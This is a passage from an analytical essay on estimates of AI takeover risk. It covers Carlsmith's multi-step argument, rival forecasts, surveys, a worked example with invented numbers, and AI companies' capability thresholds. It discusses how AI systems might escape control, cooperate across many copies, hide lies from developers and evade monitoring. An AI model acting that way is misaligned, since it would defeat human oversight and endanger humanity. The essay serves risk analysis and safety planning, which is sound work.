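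| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

Takeover is the fifth step, so Carlsmith's figure for takeover was slightly above 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He warned readers not to rely on the exact number. When he tried low and high values for each step, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

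The systems in the first step must be able to make plans and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. They must also have "advanced capability", which means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. He does not require AGI or superintelligence, so a system with very uneven abilities could qualify. He also counts a group of smaller systems working together.

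So his argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. He accepts that intelligence has many dimensions, but points out that the quality of a house does too, and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack.

The definition is loose on purpose. Carlsmith says it probably includes some systems that wouldn't be very threatening even in large numbers, and that he has yet to hear of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger. A low bar makes the first step more likely. But the fifth step depends on how far the systems exceed that bar, which the definition leaves open. One reader may picture a system slightly better than the best human hackers and engineers, and another a system far better than everyone at everything. They could reasonably give very different estimates for the fifth step, even if they agree about everything else.

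### Where his reviewers disagree

Other people have since put their own numbers on the same six steps. They include a group of superforecasters (people with an excellent record at predicting political and economic events) and Daniel Kokotajlo:

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (2023) | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems feasible | 65% | 80% | 77% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% |
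| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 75% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** | **44%** |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps. They put the chance of reaching a trillion dollars of damage at 10%, close to his 13.5%. Most of the disagreement is about whether humanity would then lose power, which they thought was eight times less likely than he did. They also doubted that losing power would be a catastrophe, which is partly a question about values.

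The superforecasters and Kokotajlo gave overall estimates of 1% and 65%, both higher than the product of their answers to the individual questions. This is a known problem with long chains of probabilities. To answer the fifth question properly, a forecaster has to imagine a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and nobody has managed to stop it, but people tend to answer for the world they live in.

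The superforecasters' answers also show how much the name of a capability level matters. They gave an 80% chance that the systems Carlsmith defined would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. Carlsmith wasn't sure that the two definitions differ enough to justify the gap.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, changed the definition openly. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he uses a shorter version of the argument, with three steps:

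| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Systems feasible | 65% | 85% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe systems disempower humanity, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **77%** |

If we put Soares's figures into Carlsmith's column one at a time, the first raises the total from 5% to 6%, the second to 12% and the third to 22%. The last step again matters most, and it is the one that depends on how capable the systems are.

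Soares worries about "AI systems that can carry out long and deep cognitive chains", deep enough to design things like self-spreading nanomachines. He thinks the main bottleneck for such technologies is thinking, because an AI system with an internet connection could get money anonymously and hire people to do the laboratory work. He also expects ability to grow in jumps. In his example, getting 90% of the way to understanding how your nanomachines will behave doesn't make them 90% as useful. He also says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds.

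Carlsmith found the second example more convincing than the first. He replied that the earliest aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and that it took years of improvement before one could cross the Atlantic. An almost-finished technology is often useful.

They may both be right. If different technologies become possible at different levels of ability, a system's overall usefulness can rise smoothly even though each technology arrives suddenly. But a takeover plan that relies on one technology will fail until the system can build it. Whether a system's ability to take over grows in jumps therefore depends partly on how many different plans would work.

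### A gap large enough to settle the outcome

Soares and Yudkowsky later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a wide audience. The book argues that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). The book's description compares a conflict between people and superintelligence to a chess match that the best human players have no real chance of winning against a modern program.

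The systems in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are much more capable than Carlsmith's. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes them as "smarter than humans at everything", with no weak skill that could spoil a plan. Adler's review notes that the book's claim also assumes someone builds superintelligence, so it doesn't cover what happens if progress stops earlier. Carlsmith's 5% estimate includes a 35% chance that his systems won't be feasible by 2070. Assuming they are feasible raises his estimate only to 8%, so the condition explains little of the difference between his estimate and the book's.

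The size of the gap between human and AI capability explains more of the risk estimate. In Adler's account, Yudkowsky and Soares think people could probably solve alignment with enough attempts, but that a superintelligence might allow only one. In their argument, the gap therefore means both that AI would win any conflict and that people couldn't learn from a first failure. If the first system to turn against people were only slightly more capable than them, it might do a lot of damage but still lose, and developers would then know much more about what had gone wrong.

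Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses the book of building its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. The criticism has some merit, because the book treats intelligence as skill at predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes. An AI system much better than humanity at steering the world will, more or less by definition, get its way in a conflict with humanity. That isn't a fallacy, but it leaves the hard question of whether anyone can build a system that fits the definition. Being better than people at designing experiments, writing software and persuading strangers might not be enough, because steering also takes resources. In chess, for example, a grandmaster with an extra knight can beat a far stronger program.

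According to Lawfare's review, the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The second and third depend on how strong the systems are in each ability. If all abilities pass the human level at the same time, there may be little time beforehand for anything useful to happen.

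### What surveys say about the AI's level

Surveys of experts mostly leave the level of ability to the reader's imagination:

| Who answered | What the question says about the AI | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | "future AI advances" | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | "future advanced AI systems" that humans are unable to control | the same | 10% |
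| Superforecasters, 2022 | no level given | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 2.1% |
| Experts on AI, 2022 | no level given | the same | 12% |
| Attendees of a summit on existential risk, 2026 | no AI system specified | extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The two rows for AI researchers come from AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 people, and they are inconsistent. The estimate for extinction through loss of control of AI is higher than the estimate for extinction from advances in AI of any kind, which includes loss of control. Different researchers answered the two questions, and the mention of control probably made those who read it think of a particular scenario.

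In the same survey, answers about capability were very sensitive to wording. On average, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, though the two levels of capability are nearly the same, since a machine that can do every task can do every job.

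Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that merely asking people for a probability of extinction encourages them to treat extinction as a serious possibility. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and concludes that most aren't focused on the existential threat. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because a person can give a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud or unemployment. The people at the summit are a very different sample because most had chosen to work on these risks.

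The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that different views of how capable AI will become don't explain all of the disagreement about risk. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were very concerned about AI. They spent eight weeks reading and arguing about the subject. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Yet the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

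The groups agreed that AI would pass the human level nearly everywhere, but their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150. The question didn't specify how far AI would exceed people or what the remaining 5% of domains would be, and different assumptions about these may explain some of the disagreement. The sceptics also expected slower change. Over the next thousand years, and with a broader definition of a bad outcome, the estimates were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

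### One calculation under three readings

An example with invented numbers shows how much the reading of "capability" matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the leading AI systems at some future date have goals that would lead them to seek control. This number stays fixed. Then

chance of takeover = 30% × chance that the systems have the ability they need × chance that they succeed if they have it

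Success here covers everything outside the systems, such as computing power, money, luck and human defences. It starts at 50% under all three readings.

If the systems have **one general level** of ability, then passing the level needed for takeover gives them every skill they need. The chance that they pass it is 60%, so the chance of takeover is 30% × 60% × 50% = 9%.

In the **jagged profile** case, takeover needs four skills, such as hacking, persuasion, strategy and running long projects, and it fails if any one of them is too weak. Each skill has a 60% chance of being good enough, independently of the others, so the chance that all four are good enough is 0.6⁴, or 13%. The chance of takeover is then 1.9%.

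**Many copies at human level.** As in Karnofsky's argument, no skill has to be superhuman, so the chance that the systems are capable enough is higher, at 90%. But a large number of copies would also have to escape human control and work together, and the chance of that is 20%. The chance of takeover is 2.7%.

The next table changes one input at a time:

| Change | One level | Jagged profile | Many copies |
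|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Each chance of sufficient ability is 10 points higher | 10.5% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| Takeover needs two skills, not four | | 5.4% | |
| The four skills correlate at 0.7 | | 5.5% | |
| Copies escape and cooperate: 60%, not 20% | | | 8.1% |
| Success: 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Success: 95% | 17% | 3.7% | 5.1% |

The chance of success affects the result most. Raising it from 5% to 95% multiplies the result by 19 under every reading. These two values match the superforecasters' and Kokotajlo's answers to Carlsmith's fifth question, although that question differs slightly because it assumes AI has already done great damage.

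The risk also depends on how strongly the skills correlate. (The 5.5% figure assumes that skill levels follow a normal distribution.) A correlation of 0.7 nearly triples the risk compared with independent skills, because a system that has one of the four skills probably has the rest. AI models' benchmark scores correlate about this strongly, but the example depends on how strongly the skills needed for a takeover will correlate in future systems, which benchmarks don't measure.

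A jagged profile mostly delays the risk of takeover. When each skill's chance of being good enough rises from 60% to 95%, the chance of takeover becomes 14% with one general level and 12% with four independent skills. The example assumes only one route to takeover. Adding routes that need different skills would raise the 12% figure.

In practice, people don't choose the inputs independently. Someone who thinks of ability as a single level usually imagines systems far above the human level, and so thinks success is likely. Someone who thinks of ability as separate skills tends to imagine a system that is barely capable enough and faces strong opposition. The first person estimates the takeover risk at 17% and the second at 0.2%, nearly 90 times lower, although they agree about the chance of bad goals.

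Timelines can rest on the same assumption. The AI Futures Project's forecast for superintelligence uses skill at AI research to estimate ability at everything else, and the group calls this conversion very rough.

### Whether people would see it coming

The readings also imply different amounts of warning. In the example with four independent skills, there is an 84% chance that the systems have some but not all of the skills at the chosen date. People could then see an AI system that is very good at hacking but bad at everything else. If the skills have a correlation of 0.7, the chance falls to 44%. If one general level determines all four skills, the chance is zero because they arrive together.

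Even with a single level, people might still get some warning, because ability could rise slowly enough for them to see weaker versions of all four skills first. How much warning they get would then depend on how long AI spends at levels where it can do serious harm but can't take over. Soares expects this range of levels to be narrow. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots, in which AI systems visibly try to gain power but people can still correct them. This expectation is one of his main reasons for thinking that damage on the scale of a trillion dollars may never happen.

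However, he doesn't think warning shots would be enough. Developers could notice a problem without solving it, and a quick fix can hide it. If they penalize a system for the lies they catch, they may teach it to tell only lies they won't catch. More capable systems are also better at predicting which attempts people will detect. The number of incidents could fall because the systems have become safe or because they have become better at avoiding detection, and these would look alike from outside.

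Carlsmith adds in a footnote that the understanding a system needs to see the benefits of power is close to what it needs to see the downsides of getting caught. If a system gains the second soon after the first, the period of clumsy attempts to gain power could be very short, even if AI progress is gradual overall.

People may also see the warning and carry on. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments began discussing it at a high level in the late 1960s, but emissions are still a problem. Carlsmith also gives counterexamples: nuclear accidents led several countries to build fewer reactors, and nobody has turned human cloning into an industry.

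If the danger comes from many copies at human level, tests of a single system may give no warning. The warning signs would be the number of copies running, the amount of unsupervised computing power, and incidents in which agents cooperate without permission, as in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The first two are easier to measure than intelligence, at least for companies and governments with access to the data centres. But good behaviour by a few copies is weak evidence that many would behave well, since they might rebel only once they could win.

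### Thresholds for one domain at a time

Several AI companies set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. A company can therefore decide how to handle a model without first deciding how intelligent it is.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, and the 2025 version applies them to cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the precautions OpenAI took beforehand. It limited the full cyber abilities to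 a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help making known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 covers help making novel ones that could do far more harm. Anthropic says in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judges that the model hasn't reached CB-2.

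These thresholds have advantages over an overall score. Evaluators can test whether a model breaks into well-defended systems without deciding how to weight hacking against other skills. A company can also match the safeguard to the danger, and if dangerous abilities arrive separately, it can deal with them one at a time.

If abilities rise together, separate thresholds can make a model seem safer than it is. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of passing the threshold for each of the four skills in the example. If the skills are independent, a model that has passed one threshold has a 22% chance of having passed the other three as well. If they correlate at 0.7, the chance is 61%. A Critical rating in cybersecurity would then also be evidence of high ability in the other areas, and a company that responded only with safeguards for cybersecurity would be ignoring most of the information in the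 rating.

A model could also score just below every threshold. Each result would look acceptable, but the combination might be dangerous, because an attacker who is nearly the best at hacking, persuasion and planning can use each skill to support the others. A company can also leave a skill out of its framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from the areas its framework covers in 2025, although Carlsmith lists it among the abilities that bring power.

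The thresholds for weapons measure how much a model would help a person who wants to do harm. Takeover risk depends on what the model would do for its own ends, and on how many copies could act together. A model might give terrorists little help and still be good at evading its developer's monitoring.

Companies could fix some of this without going back to a single scale. When a model passes one threshold, they could immediately repeat the tests in every other area and assume the results will be worse than last time. They could also test whole routes to takeover, with several copies of the model working together and a person doing the tasks the model is worst at. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in about seven months, so if other abilities rise at a similar pace, the company would have to design these tests before it needs them.
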